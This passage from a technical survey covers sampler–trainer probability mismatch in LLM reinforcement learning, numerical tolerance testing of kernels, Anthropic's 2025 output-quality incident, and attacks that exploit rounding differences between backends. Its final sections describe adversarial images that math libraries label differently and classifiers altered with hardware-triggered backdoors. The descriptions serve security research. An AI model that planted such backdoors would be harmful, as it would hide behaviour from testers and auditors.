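With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the ratio is 1.11 for a token with 50% probability but only 1.002 for one with 99%. The measured spread of $\varepsilon$ hardly depended on $p$.

In an ordinary model, $\varepsilon$ stayed close to zero, as expected from bf16 rounding. The mixture-of-experts model also had some very large values, which were more common when the two programs had selected different experts in many layers. Ma and colleagues found that the selections differed in about 10% of routing decisions, and that 94% of tokens had at least one differing selection.

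*LongCat-Next* (2026), which describes a model for text, images and sound, reports that the collapse of a sequence often began with one or a few tokens that had a probability above 0.4 in the sampler but about 0.01 in the trainer. For the other tokens in the sequence, the two probabilities differed by only about 0.001. Filtering out the cases with large mismatches worked, whereas other fixes delayed the failure by only a few steps.

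### Training without a mismatch

One way to find out whether the mismatch matters is to remove it and change nothing else. Thinking Machines trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5-VL model on mathematics problems in three ways:

- Without the ratio, the reward collapsed partway through. The loss and the KL divergence both spiked around step 318.
- With the ratio, training went smoothly, and the KL divergence stayed around 0.001 with occasional spikes.
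- With bitwise identical results in both programs, the KL divergence was exactly 0, and training was also smooth.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduces VeXact, a sampler that shares its model code and kernels with the trainer and gives bitwise identical probabilities. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with VeXact and with vLLM, using a simple policy-gradient method. With vLLM, the reward on competition problems from AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 at step 280 to 0.067, while with VeXact it kept rising and reached 0.534. A 1.7-billion-parameter model without experts was also much more stable with VeXact, and a comparison using another training method gave the same result for three random seeds.

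These experiments are strong evidence that differences between the two programs can cause a collapse. They do not show that rounding alone is responsible, because sharing code also removes structural differences and bugs. Marek and Ryabinin point out that two independent codebases can each have bugs that subtly change their outputs.

A mismatch does not always cause visible harm. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which presents a training framework, reports a run in which identical kernels reduced the gap between sampling and training to exactly zero for a four-billion-parameter model. The reward curve was the same as in the ordinary run, but generating the answers took longer.

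Most developers keep two different engines and use some other remedy. The remedies rest on different assumptions:

| Remedy | Assumption | What it leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting by the ratio, usually with a cap | Ratios above the cap carry little useful information | The gap itself |
| fp16 instead of bf16 | Rounding causes most of the gap, and no value exceeds the range of fp16 | Faults, and some swaps between nearly tied experts |
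| Replaying the sampler's experts | Routing causes most of the gap | Rounding in the other operators |
| Identical kernels | Engineers can match every operator in both programs | Differences due to outdated weights |
| Smaller weight updates | The gap is dangerous only when updates are too large | The initial gap |

### More significant bits

Changing the number format tests the effect of rounding more specifically. Qi and colleagues selected 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved in 20 to 80% of attempts. The model could already solve every problem sometimes, so a sound training method should bring its accuracy on them close to 100%. They then compared several methods, including GRPO, a common one that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two training libraries.

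| Method | Format | Highest training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without correction | bf16 | 73%, 84% | collapsed |
| GRPO with capped token ratios | bf16 | 82%, 88% | collapsed |
| GRPO, discarding answers with a large ratio | bf16 | 95% | stable but slow |
| Policy gradient with the full ratio | fp16 | 99% | stable |

Switching to fp16 made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller. Training in bf16 and sampling in fp32 also prevented the collapse, but sampling took nearly three times as long. The number format made little difference to the original model's test scores, so the benefit came from better training rather than more accurate inference.

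Two later studies found that fp16 was not enough. Zhang and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on competition mathematics, and the fp16 run collapsed much like the bf16 run. Yu and colleagues, who proposed a correction called calibrated importance sampling (CIS), trained three mixture-of-experts models on GSM8K and measured their average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Model | No correction | fp16 | CIS |
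|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 30.99% | 31.02% | 34.78% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 35.83% | 36.07% | 37.16% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 68.26% | 68.53% | 69.88% |

The gains from fp16 are smaller than the variation between random seeds. Yu and colleagues note that higher precision does not ensure that the two programs select the same experts. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Qi and colleagues saw a benefit for a mixture-of-experts model, and the model in the fp16 run by Zhang and colleagues has no experts. The studies also used different training problems, and the largest model tested by Yu and colleagues solved 95% of GSM8K before training. Fp16 narrows the gap, but how much this helps seems to depend on the rest of the setup.

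### Replaying the sampler's experts

Ma and colleagues address routing directly with Rollout Routing Replay, a method that records the experts the sampler selects for each token and makes the trainer use the same ones. The trainer still computes each selected expert's weight, so the router can continue to learn. Replay halved the KL divergence of the 30-billion-parameter model, bringing it close to that of the model without experts, and made training 3.45% slower.

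The table shows the best average score on four mathematics tests during runs of up to 180 steps, with one update per batch of answers.

| Starting model | GRPO | GRPO with capped ratios | GRPO with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 62.2, collapsed at step 60 | 66.2, collapsed at step 105 | 71.8, no collapse |
| Base | 61.7, collapsed at step 105 | 69.2, no collapse | 70.7, no collapse |

Replay also helped on software tasks, where plain GRPO collapsed after about 90 steps. Combining replay with capped ratios gave slightly lower scores than replay alone.

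Zheng and colleagues got a different result with a model of the same size. With one update per batch, replay reduced the mismatch but did not improve performance, and training without the ratio collapsed quickly whether or not they used replay. The most stable method was a basic policy gradient with the ratio. They suggest that the results differ because Ma and colleagues ran at most 180 steps and sampled in bf16, whereas Zheng and colleagues sampled in fp8, which creates a larger mismatch.

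Replay also has a drawback in principle, because the trainer improves a network whose experts were chosen in advance, and the router may choose different experts when it runs freely. When Zheng and colleagues made several updates per batch, however, the benefits of replay outweighed this drawback, and training remained stable only with both replay and clipping.

### Weighting and clipping

With several updates per batch, the trainer's weights move away from those that generated the answers. The full ratio for a token then has two factors:

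$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}}.$$

The first factor comes from the difference in software and the second from the change in weights. GRPO and the older method PPO clip the second factor, typically to a range of about 0.8 to 1.2, to limit how much one batch can change the model.

This leaves developers with two possible denominators, and neither solves the problem. If they divide by the sampler's recorded probabilities, kernel differences move the ratio away from 1 before any weight has changed (*AReaL-TIK*, 2026). Clipping may then discard tokens because of rounding. If the trainer recomputes the old probabilities, the ratio starts at exactly 1 but omits the first factor. Qi and colleagues estimate that the recomputation also adds roughly 25% to the cost of training.

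The VeXact paper tests both options with GRPO and a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Training reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact. With vLLM, it fell to about 0.4 with the recorded probabilities and eventually to almost zero with recomputed ones. Capping the software ratio for each token and also rejecting answers with a large total mismatch brought the reward close to the VeXact result. But these experiments had VeXact as a reference, and without one it is hard to know where to set the limits.

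Some limit on the ratio is usually necessary because rare, very large ratios make the update erratic. In one mixture-of-experts model, Yu and colleagues found that ratios above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance. Their method, CIS, caps the ratio at $1 + \lambda(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. With their setting of $\lambda = 2.3$, the cap is 2.15 for a token at 50% and 1.023 for one at 99%, and both caps correspond to the same shift in log-odds. On the smallest model, CIS gave an average accuracy of 34.78%, compared with 31.40% for a fixed cap of 2. Discarding tokens outside a fixed range did almost as well as CIS, at 34.18%.

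Marek and Ryabinin's method, score centering, computes the drift at each position and subtracts it from the update, without using ratios. In the example with A and B, the drift is 0.01, so the two possible updates become 0.49 and −0.51. Their average under the sampler's probabilities is 0.51 × 0.49 − 0.49 × 0.51 = 0. The correction doesn't depend on which token the sampler picked, so a rare token cannot make it very large.

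Marek and Ryabinin made the mismatch much larger than ordinary rounding would, so that short runs would show clear differences between methods. With 8-bit integers in the sampler and a 4-bit attention cache, a 30-billion-parameter model reached 30% training accuracy with score centering and 12% with capped ratios. All other methods ended below 5%. With an fp8 sampler, which caused a smaller mismatch, training was stable for 800 steps even without a correction.

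### Which program the training should improve

Weighting by the ratio corrects the gradient for the model as the trainer computes it, but users receive answers from the model as an inference engine computes it. Qi and colleagues call the resulting loss of performance the deployment gap. The VeXact researchers looked for this effect in the first ten steps of a training run on GSM8K. They found that 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction, given the reward, when vLLM was the sampler, compared with none when VeXact was.

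Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2026), in *Sampler Replay*, therefore argue that training should improve the sampler. The answers then come from the right distribution, so they need no ratio. The remaining error is that the trainer computes $\nabla \log \pi$ instead of $\nabla \log \mu$, because inference engines cannot compute gradients. Their method brings the two gradients closer by inserting the sampler's recorded logits and intermediate results into the trainer's computation. They prove that inserting only the logits is equivalent to score centering, so score centering also fits their view of the problem.

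The full method also gives less weight to tokens with a large mismatch. On a puzzle game with a heavily compressed sampler, it solved 55.9% of test puzzles after 600 steps, compared with 45.6% for score centering. On a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, the full method only matched score centering, and it collapsed without the extra weighting. Most of these tests used compressed samplers, so the advantage may be smaller when the sampling and training software differ only in ordinary rounding.

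### Whether rounding causes the collapse

Qi and colleagues regard low precision as the root cause of the mismatch and the resulting instability. Zhang and colleagues conclude instead that the mismatch is part of an optimization problem. Their bf16 run collapsed at around step 300. When they kept the same software and number format but cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$, the mismatch stayed small and the run did not collapse. They suggest that large updates may move the weights into regions where the model amplifies rounding errors more strongly.

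Their remedy lowers the learning rate in stages, timed by a sudden increase in answer length. In their runs, the average answer grew from about 1,000 to between 3,000 and 4,000 tokens at around step 100, well before the collapse. The schedule stabilized both bf16 and fp16 training, while most forms of importance weighting only delayed the collapse. *Ring-Zero* (2026), on the training of a trillion-parameter model, also shows that the training method affects the gap between the two programs, which grew without limit when a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point was removed.

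These findings are compatible with the VeXact experiments. Training collapsed with mismatched software but not with identical software, so the mismatch was a cause in those runs. Smaller updates prevented collapse despite mismatched software, so a mismatch alone is not enough to cause it. The size of the gap at collapse is weak evidence for either side, because an unstable run can enlarge the gap. Before some of their runs collapsed, Qi and colleagues saw tokens with a probability near 1 in one program and near 0 in the other, although both had the same weights.

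Drift plausibly links the two explanations. Rounding introduces a small bias, which accumulates over repeated updates at a rate that depends on the training method. Drift could also explain why reports conflict. Marek and Ryabinin cite one team whose fp8 sampling was stable with a simple correction and another whose runs diverged despite bf16 sampling and efforts to reduce the mismatch. They argue that a mild mismatch may need more steps to cause a collapse. In their experiments, a larger mismatch did cause collapse sooner, but they inferred the behaviour of long runs with a mild mismatch from short runs with a severe one.

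## Telling rounding differences from faults

When a sampler and a trainer assign different probabilities to the same token, the cause may be rounding, a bug in one of the programs, or both. Engineers also have to tell rounding from bugs whenever they write a new kernel, move a model to another chip or upgrade a library. They need a test that accepts every result that legitimate rounding can produce and rejects real errors. They rarely have the exact answer to compare against. Usually they have only another implementation, which has rounding errors of its own.

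### The usual test

Most kernel tests run the new kernel and a reference on the same input. They accept an output element $o$ if it is close enough to the reference value $r$:

$$|o - r| \le \text{atol} + \text{rtol}\cdot|r|.$$

The relative tolerance, rtol, allows larger differences for larger values, and the absolute tolerance, atol, covers values near zero. The reference is usually PyTorch's own operator in the same number format. Shi lists the default tolerances of PyTorch's comparison function, and the last column gives them in unit roundoffs.

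| Format | atol | rtol | rtol in unit roundoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | $10^{-5}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{-2}$ | 4.1 |
| fp16 | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-3}$ | 2.0 |
| fp32 | $10^{-5}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 22 |

If the bf16 reference value is 2, for example, the test accepts anything between about 1.968 and 2.032.

Developers often override these defaults. One bf16 test in Liger-Kernel has an absolute tolerance of 10,000. AMD's aiter library had a hard-coded value of 100 in its mixture-of-experts tests, and a proposal would replace it with a formula based on the number format and the length of the sums. Shi searched the history of 11 kernel libraries and estimates that developers loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them. Some of these changes may have been justified, but a looser tolerance makes small faults harder to catch.

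### Why one tolerance does not fit all inputs

A vLLM test of the kernels for Mamba2 had very loose tolerances. Mamba2 is a type of language model that carries a running state through the text instead of using attention. The kernels process text in chunks, and a wrong memory offset corrupted the output when a new sequence started partway through certain chunks. For most chunk sizes, the test's absolute and relative tolerances were both 0.5, so if the reference value was 1, the test accepted anything from 0 to 2.

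The original test probably missed the fault mainly because of its limited coverage, not its tolerance. It compared only one small part of the output, and it left out bf16 for batches that combine several sequences. When Shi replayed the fault on inputs that triggered it, the same tolerance caught it in 75 of 80 runs. The developers later widened the test's coverage and reduced the tolerance to between 0.005 and 0.01.

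A test can also reject a correct kernel if the reference is less accurate than the kernel. In the RMSNorm gradient described earlier, Liger's kernel almost matched the fp64 value, while PyTorch's bf16 computation was 24% too high. The two differ by about nine times what PyTorch's default tolerances allow, so the test rejects Liger's more accurate result. Tests with these defaults rejected 24% of Shi's runs of correct Liger kernels and every run of the correct vLLM kernels.

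An fp64 reference solves this problem, but the size of legitimate errors still depends on the input. Shi emulated correct versions of the RMSNorm gradient kernel with different reduction orders and found the smallest tolerance that passed all of them. With atol equal to rtol and PyTorch as the reference, this tolerance was 0.00625 for ordinary random inputs and 0.125 for rows with a mean square close to $\epsilon$, where normalization amplifies rounding errors. A developer who sets the tolerance for the difficult rows makes it 20 times too loose for the ordinary ones.

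### Computing a bound for each output

Shi's tool, numoracle, calculates a separate tolerance for every output element. The developer writes a short program that defines the exact mathematics and specifies the precision plan. Any kernel that follows the plan counts as correct, whatever its reduction order. The tool then runs the program in fp64 and keeps track of how large the error in each value could be:

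1. It treats the inputs as exact.
2. Where the plan rounds a value $v$, it adds an error of up to $u(|v| + E)$, where $E$ is the limit on the error so far.
3. When a later operation multiplies the value by a weight or applies a function, it scales the error by the weight or by the function's slope. It also allows for the curvature of the function and for approximations in the math library.
4. When it adds values, it combines errors from different roundings as the square root of the sum of their squares. It adds errors from the same rounding in full, because they cannot cancel.
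5. For each output, it calculates the bound
$$B = D + \min(W, \lambda R), \qquad \lambda = \sqrt{2\ln(8N/\delta)}.$$

Here $W$ is the worst-case sum of the rounding errors, and $R$ is the smaller total from step 4. $D$ covers everything the tool does not treat as random, such as the library approximations. $N$ is the number of outputs, and $\delta$ is the acceptable probability of a false alarm for the whole kernel call. Shi sets $\delta$ to one in a million. With 4,096 outputs, $\lambda$ is about 7.

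The earlier RMSNorm example, with a normalized entry of 1.0115 and a weight of 1.25, shows how the bound depends on the precision plan. The exact product is 1.264375. If the plan rounds to bf16 both before and after the multiplication, each rounding can contribute an error of about 0.0049, so $W$ is 0.0099. This is smaller than $\lambda R$, so it is the bound. The kernel that rounds first returns 1.2578125, which has an error of 0.0066 and passes. If the plan rounds only once, the bound falls to 0.0049 and the same result fails. The statistical part of the formula makes no difference with two roundings, but it makes the bound much tighter for long sums.

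Step 4 is needed because rounding errors can repeat, as in the earlier sum of 4,096 identical products, where the total error was 8. Numoracle detects that these errors come from one rounding and gives a bound of 17.1, so it accepts the correct kernel.

The tool also checks the final rounding directly. Suppose the value before rounding must lie between 1.9035 and 1.9045. The nearest bf16 numbers are 1.8984375 and 1.90625, and every value in this range is closer to 1.90625. A kernel that cuts off the extra bits instead of rounding returns 1.8984375. Its error of about 0.0056 is less than the unit roundoff times the value, about 0.0074, so the result would pass a simple relative tolerance. It fails the rounding check because no value in the range correctly rounds to 1.8984375.

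The promised false-alarm rate depends on four assumptions:

- Each rounding error averages zero, whatever the earlier errors were.
- The chip's math functions and matrix units stay within limits that the tool measures in a short calibration.
- No value overflows or leaves the domain of a function such as the logarithm.
- The fp64 calculation is close enough to exact arithmetic.

The first assumption is an idealization because a fixed input produces the same rounding errors every time. $\delta$ is therefore a probability in a mathematical model, not the share of tests that will fail in practice. A stricter mode drops this assumption and uses worst-case bounds, which are wider and miss some faults. If the tool cannot rule out an overflow, it reports the result as inconclusive.

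### What the bounds caught and missed

Shi tested 13 operators from Liger-Kernel, Unsloth and vLLM on two generations of NVIDIA GPU. To measure sensitivity, Shi planted faults by making small edits to the kernels, such as leaving out a conversion to fp32, cutting off digits instead of rounding, or shifting a block boundary by one. A fault counted as caught only if the test rejected the faulty kernel and accepted the correct one on the same input. The table combines the results for the three libraries on one GPU.

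| Test | Correct runs rejected | Planted faults caught (of 124) |
|---|---|---|
| Numoracle | 0% | 116 |
| Formula proposed for aiter | 17.9% | 83 |
| Each library's own tolerances | 8.2% | 77 |
| atol = rtol = 0.01 | 5.8% | 76 |
| PyTorch's defaults | 33.6% | 59 |

PyTorch's default tolerances caught the fewest faults, although they are the strictest for many values. They rejected every correct vLLM run, so they could not distinguish any of the 44 vLLM faults from correct behaviour. KernelBench, a benchmark for kernels written by language models, also uses the tolerances in the fourth row for 16-bit formats.

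Numoracle also accepted all 30,000 runs in which Shi had changed a kernel in harmless ways, for example by using a different block size.

Careful tuning can make fixed tolerances much better, but only for inputs like those used in the tuning. Shi chose the best tolerance for each Liger operator with full knowledge of the planted faults. These tolerances caught 52 of the 53 faults, two more than numoracle, with no false alarms on the main inputs, but they rejected 70% of correct runs on rows with a mean square or variance close to $\epsilon$. Shi also tried 400 ways of tuning tolerances in advance on ordinary inputs. Of those that kept false alarms to 1% or less on every group of Liger inputs, none caught more than 31 of the 53 faults.

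Three of the eight faults that numoracle missed were misplaced $\epsilon$ terms, which hardly affect ordinary rows. On rows with a tiny mean square, numoracle caught every instance of the $\epsilon$ faults it could test. A test that accepts all correct results cannot detect a fault from the output alone if a correct kernel could return the same value. The tester then has to choose a different input or look at intermediate values.

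Averaging over many runs does not easily overcome this limit, because correct kernels can also have systematic errors. In Shi's tests, one correct gradient kernel deviated from the fp64 value in the same direction every time.

Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than real ones, so Shi also replayed nine historical changes to the three libraries. Numoracle detected the fault in eight and accepted all the corrected versions. The ninth change made a kernel's rounding match that of another library. The older kernel was more accurate than that library, so it had no accuracy fault to detect.

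The bounds take some effort to use. Most reference programs are under 30 lines long, but a mistake in the precision plan can cause false alarms or hide faults. During development, for example, the plan for a bf16 product mistakenly specified fp32. The checks typically took about 80 times as long as the kernel itself. That adds only a few milliseconds per call, which is acceptable in a test but not while a model is serving users.

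### Comparing several libraries

Differential testing runs several implementations of an operator and looks for disagreements, so it doesn't need an exact reference. Two tools from 2021 applied related ideas to single operators. *Predoo* searched for inputs that maximized the precision errors of TensorFlow operators. *Duo* mutated inputs and compared the results of the same operator in several libraries.

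*Testing Deep Learning Library APIs via Cross-Framework Differential Fuzzing* (Duan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to seven libraries, including PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX. Its tool, XAMT, first matches functions that have different names but should do the same thing, such as PyTorch's `clamp` and TensorFlow's `clip_by_value`. It runs the matched functions on an ordinary input and keeps those whose outputs agree. It then repeatedly changes the inputs, favouring changes that increase the disagreement between libraries. These inputs include extreme values, infinities and "not a number".

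XAMT formed 676 groups from 2,563 functions and found 72 reproducible discrepancies: four crashes and 68 inconsistent outputs. Developers had confirmed 25 of the 72 and fixed 23 of those. Duan and colleagues also reran 50 cases on both a CPU and a GPU and found no discrepancies between the two. A library can produce the same wrong output on every chip, so comparing chips cannot replace comparing independent implementations.

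XAMT requires functions to agree on an ordinary input before it starts searching, so it excludes any function that gives a wrong answer on that input. Libraries may also share a mistake, which comparing them would not reveal. They may also follow different conventions, as with asymmetric padding, so a disagreement does not show which result is wrong.

For finite numbers, XAMT uses a fixed absolute tolerance of 0.001, which has the same weakness as the tolerances in kernel tests. Neighbouring fp32 numbers near 100,000 are 0.0078 apart, so two correct results of that size can fail the check. If the outputs are around 0.0001, a function that always returned zero would pass. The tolerance can be used to flag cases for investigation, but exceeding it does not by itself show that a disagreement is a fault.

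### Repeating a computation with random rounding

Stochastic arithmetic, the method behind Chen's tool noisefloat, estimates how much of a result rounding could have changed. If the tool's randomly rounded copies of a computation have mean $\bar y$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the estimated number of reliable decimal digits is

$$C = \log_{10}\frac{\sqrt{s}\,|\bar y|}{\tau\,\sigma},$$

where $s = 3$ is the number of copies and $\tau$ is a constant from the Student t distribution, about 4.3 for three copies at 95% confidence. For example, if the copies return 1.0, 1.0078125 and 1.0078125, the mean is about 1.0052 and the standard deviation is 0.0045. This gives $C \approx 1.95$, or about two reliable digits.

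An estimate of how many digits are reliable helps to judge whether rounding explains a disagreement between two backends. If an operator has six reliable digits on a given input but the backends differ in the third, rounding is an unlikely explanation. Rounding alone could explain the same difference if only two digits were reliable.

A low count of reliable digits can also mean that a formula is unsuitable. The difference $\sqrt{x+1} - \sqrt{x}$ has no reliable digits in simulated single precision at $x = 10^{14}$, because the two roots are almost equal. The equivalent formula $1/(\sqrt{x+1} + \sqrt{x})$ has about 6.4. Similarly, a softmax that computes $e^z$ directly overflows for scores near 1,000, while one that first subtracts the largest score does not. The direct version is mathematically correct, so a test on small scores would not reveal the problem.

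Stochastic arithmetic measures how sensitive a computation is to rounding, but not whether the computation is correct. A kernel that skips the last term of a sum would skip it in all three randomly rounded copies, so the copies could agree to many digits even though the result is wrong.

The three copies that noisefloat uses give only a rough estimate. If a result involves only one random rounding, all three copies round the same way a quarter of the time, and noisefloat then reports its maximum number of digits. It also cannot change the roundings inside a vendor's matrix kernel, so if the copies of the inputs are too similar, it perturbs them by about one unit roundoff before the multiplication and measures how much the output changes.

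The method can be slow, so it is better suited to examining suspicious operators than to checking every request to a deployed model. Computing a determinant one number at a time took 128 times as long as usual in PyTorch and 1,124 times as long in NumPy.

### Finding the faulty part of a large system

Testing operators one at a time can miss errors in how a system connects them. A distributed training program, for example, may compute every matrix product correctly but combine the results from the wrong GPUs. *TTrace* looks for such errors by comparing the distributed program with a simpler version that runs on one device:

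1. It runs the single-device version twice, once on a random input and once on the same input with a change about the size of a rounding error. The differences between the two runs provide a separate threshold for each layer.
2. It runs both versions for one training step with the same weights and data, and records the intermediate values and gradients.
3. It puts the pieces from different GPUs back together and compares them with the values from the single-device version.
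4. If a difference exceeds its threshold, it runs the comparison again but gives every part of the model the same fresh input in both versions. An error in one part can then no longer affect the parts after it, so only the faulty part still stands out.

Some faults are detectable without a threshold. If several GPUs are supposed to hold the same gradient but their copies differ, the program is probably missing a step that combines them.

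TTrace detected all 11 known bugs that the researchers had reproduced from NVIDIA's training software and found three new ones, which NVIDIA confirmed. In one of the known bugs, a model split across GPUs looked up the wrong vectors for some tokens. The training loss took about 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to differ by 3% from that of a correct run. TTrace found the bug in 54 seconds. However, the method needs a trustworthy single-device version for comparison and cannot find a mistake that both versions share.

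The TeleChat3 team likewise checked whole training runs as well as individual operators, and found a difference in weight decay that no test of matrix products would have revealed.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EKKA*, studied errors in two inference engines, vLLM and SGLang, that made answers worse without causing a crash. They collected resolved bug reports and sorted the causes into four groups:

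| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| The engine's own logic, such as scheduling or compilation | 30.6% |
| The definition or configuration of a model | 25.5% |
| Kernels | 24.5% |
| Numerical precision | 19.4% |

These shares apply to problems that users noticed and developers resolved, so they don't show how common each cause is overall. The last group contains errors caused by floating-point arithmetic without a mistake in the program's logic. One example in the study is a cumulative sum in bf16. If a program adds ones in bf16, the total stops at 256, because bf16 can't represent 257 and rounds it back to 256. Each addition is correctly rounded, but the result is useless for a long text. If the precision plan requires an fp32 accumulator, the kernel has a fault. If the plan allows bf16, the plan is unsuitable.

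The other groups can look very similar in a model's output. In one case, vLLM applied a restricted form of attention to every layer of Gemma 3 instead of only some. Accuracy on one benchmark fell by nearly 30%, but the answers still read like normal text, and developers spent months investigating the wrong causes.

Ekka, the tool that Gu and colleagues built, uses a language model to match the parts of an engine with those of a trusted implementation. For each matched part it computes

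$$\mathcal R = \frac{\lVert X_T - Y_R \rVert}{\lVert X_R - Y_R \rVert + \epsilon},$$

where $X_T$ is the engine's output, $X_R$ is the trusted implementation's output in the same low precision, and $Y_R$ is its output in full precision. The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ measures the overall size of a difference. If the trusted implementation has a rounding error of 0.010 and the engine has an error of 0.011, the ratio is about 1.1. An error of 0.050 would give about 5.

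In correct parts, the 99th percentile of this ratio was at most 1.41, for both bf16 and fp8. In faulty parts, it ranged from 3.13 to more than 1,000. Ekka therefore uses a threshold of 1.5 and looks for the first part after which the ratio stays high. On 17 real errors, it included the faulty part among its three candidates in 80% of single attempts, at a cost of about $30 per case. It also diagnosed four unresolved errors, and the developers confirmed all four.

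Both TTrace and Ekka summarize a whole array in one number, which can hide a large error in a single element. Suppose an array has a million entries with typical rounding errors of 0.004, so the norm of the errors is 4. If one entry is also wrong by 1, the norm rises only to about 4.12 and the ratio to 1.03, well below Ekka's threshold. Shi's bounds would be better at finding this error because they apply to each element separately, but someone first has to write a reference program for the operator.

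### Anthropic's 2025 incident

In August and September 2025, several of Anthropic's Claude models intermittently gave worse answers than usual. Anthropic's incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), records that engineers identified the causes by September 12 and published a technical report on September 17. Willison (2025) quotes the company's denial that it lowered model quality when demand was high and its statement that infrastructure bugs alone caused the problems.

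InfoQ (2025) summarizes three overlapping bugs. A routing error affected up to 16% of requests to one model in the worst hour. Misconfigured TPU servers corrupted other responses. The third involved rounding and a compiler, and its history began months earlier.

To choose a token, Claude's software calculates each candidate's probability and keeps only the most probable candidates, up to a combined probability that is typically 0.99 or 0.999. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report, explains that the models computed these probabilities in bf16. For speed, however, the XLA compiler was allowed to convert some steps to fp32, the format the TPU's vector units use. Steps that should have identified the same token as the most probable could then give different results, and the most probable token sometimes disappeared from the list of candidates.

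As a simplified example, suppose the most probable token has a probability of 0.4030, which bf16 stores as 0.40234375. One step finds the maximum in fp32 and gets 0.4030. The next step keeps only tokens whose bf16 probability is at least that maximum. The software discards the most probable token because 0.40234375 is less than 0.4030.

Both numbers are acceptable approximations. They differ by less than 0.2%, and a test with PyTorch's bf16 tolerances would accept either. The program fails because it works only if two steps have exactly the same value, and they do not. A useful test here would check directly that the most probable token is still among the candidates.

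In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed the missing tokens and added a workaround. In late August 2025, they rewrote the code to remove the mismatch in precision. Since this seemed to solve the underlying problem, they also removed the workaround, which had been hiding another fault. The software used a fast, approximate top-k operation to find the most probable tokens. A compiler bug sometimes made this operation return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

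The fault was hard to reproduce because it also depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. Rounding can also make answers vary when the batch changes, so varying answers were not enough to identify a fault. The results were better evidence, because rounding can swap two nearly tied tokens but cannot replace a highly probable token with a very improbable one. A small program that triggered the bug on TPUs gave the right result on a CPU, so comparing chips also revealed the fault in this case.

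Anthropic normally checked new versions with benchmarks, spot checks and releases to small groups of users. A benchmark average can miss an occasional fault. A fault that spoils one answer in a hundred lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point, which is within the variation that Yuan and colleagues measured on 500 mathematics problems when they changed only the hardware and batch size.

The company withdrew the new code from Claude Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and from Claude Opus 3 on September 12. It also withdrew the code from Claude Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although engineers had been unable to reproduce the bug there. They then replaced the approximate operation with an exact one and moved some additional steps to fp32, accepting a small loss of speed.

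## Attacks, proofs and audits that depend on exact agreement

In deployment, one set of weights gives several slightly different functions, because implementations of the same operator differ numerically. Security work usually treats a trained model as one function, so a tester who sees the right label on one machine expects the same label in production, and an auditor who repeats an honest computation expects the same result. For most inputs, the top label's margin over the next is wide enough that the differences don't change the label. But an attacker can look for inputs with almost no margin, or alter a model to create them.

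### Images that math libraries label differently

In *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025) searched for images whose predicted label depends on which library does the model's matrix arithmetic. They compared five CPU libraries (Intel MKL, OpenBLAS, BLIS, Eigen and Apple Accelerate) with cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for GPUs. All the images had 8-bit pixel values, so they could be saved as standard image files. The models ran in fp32 with a batch size of one.

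The table shows how often the search found an image that two libraries labeled differently.

| Model and images | Two CPU libraries | cuBLAS and a CPU library |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, clothing | 16–22% | 17–24% |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 photographs | 9–18% | 95–96% |
| EfficientNetV2-S, ImageNet photographs | 27–44% | 100% |

The researchers attribute the high rates for cuBLAS to convolutions. In PyTorch, all the CPU setups appear to share one convolution routine, so only their fully connected layers differ. The GPU uses a separate convolution routine, so an attacker has many more rounding differences to exploit.

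These rates apply to a search designed to find inputs on which the libraries disagree. A standard attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools a model, produced a disagreement in less than 2% of cases on CIFAR-10, even between a CPU and a GPU.

Images that two libraries classify differently usually lie in small regions of disagreement. For two CPU libraries, a region rarely extended more than 100 steps, where a step is the gap between neighbouring fp32 numbers. For cuBLAS on CIFAR-10, regions could extend up to 100,000 steps. For a pixel value between 0.5 and 1, 100,000 steps is about 0.006, or one and a half of the 255 brightness levels.

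The defence that worked best adds a little noise to each image before classification. The software derives the noise from the image and a secret key, so the same image always gets the same noise, but an attacker cannot predict it. With noise about as large as the regions where the libraries disagree, the attack's success rate fell from 95% to zero for the CPU and GPU pairs on CIFAR-10, and from 18% to 0.69% for the CPU pairs, with no measured loss of accuracy. Adversarial training, which adds hostile examples to the training data, did not help enough, because it moves the boundary between labels without removing the differences between the libraries.

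The attacker needs the model's weights and must know which libraries the target uses. This is realistic for a public model in a standard framework. But someone with this access can usually also make ordinary adversarial images, which fool the model on every backend. An image that gets different labels on different backends is more useful when one machine checks an input and another acts on it. For example, a platform might approve an image after testing it on a CPU, while the production GPU gives it a different label.

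### Models altered to fail on chosen hardware

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker builds into a model, to be activated by a trigger. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller and colleagues used the GPU as the trigger. They altered image classifiers so that a chosen image got different labels on two GPUs.

They tested three classifiers on pairs of five NVIDIA devices, with 100 target images per pair. In fp32, the attack succeeded more than 94% of the time in every case except ResNet-18 on a full A100 paired with a virtual slice of one. Those two devices produced identical results, so the attack had no difference to exploit. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance.

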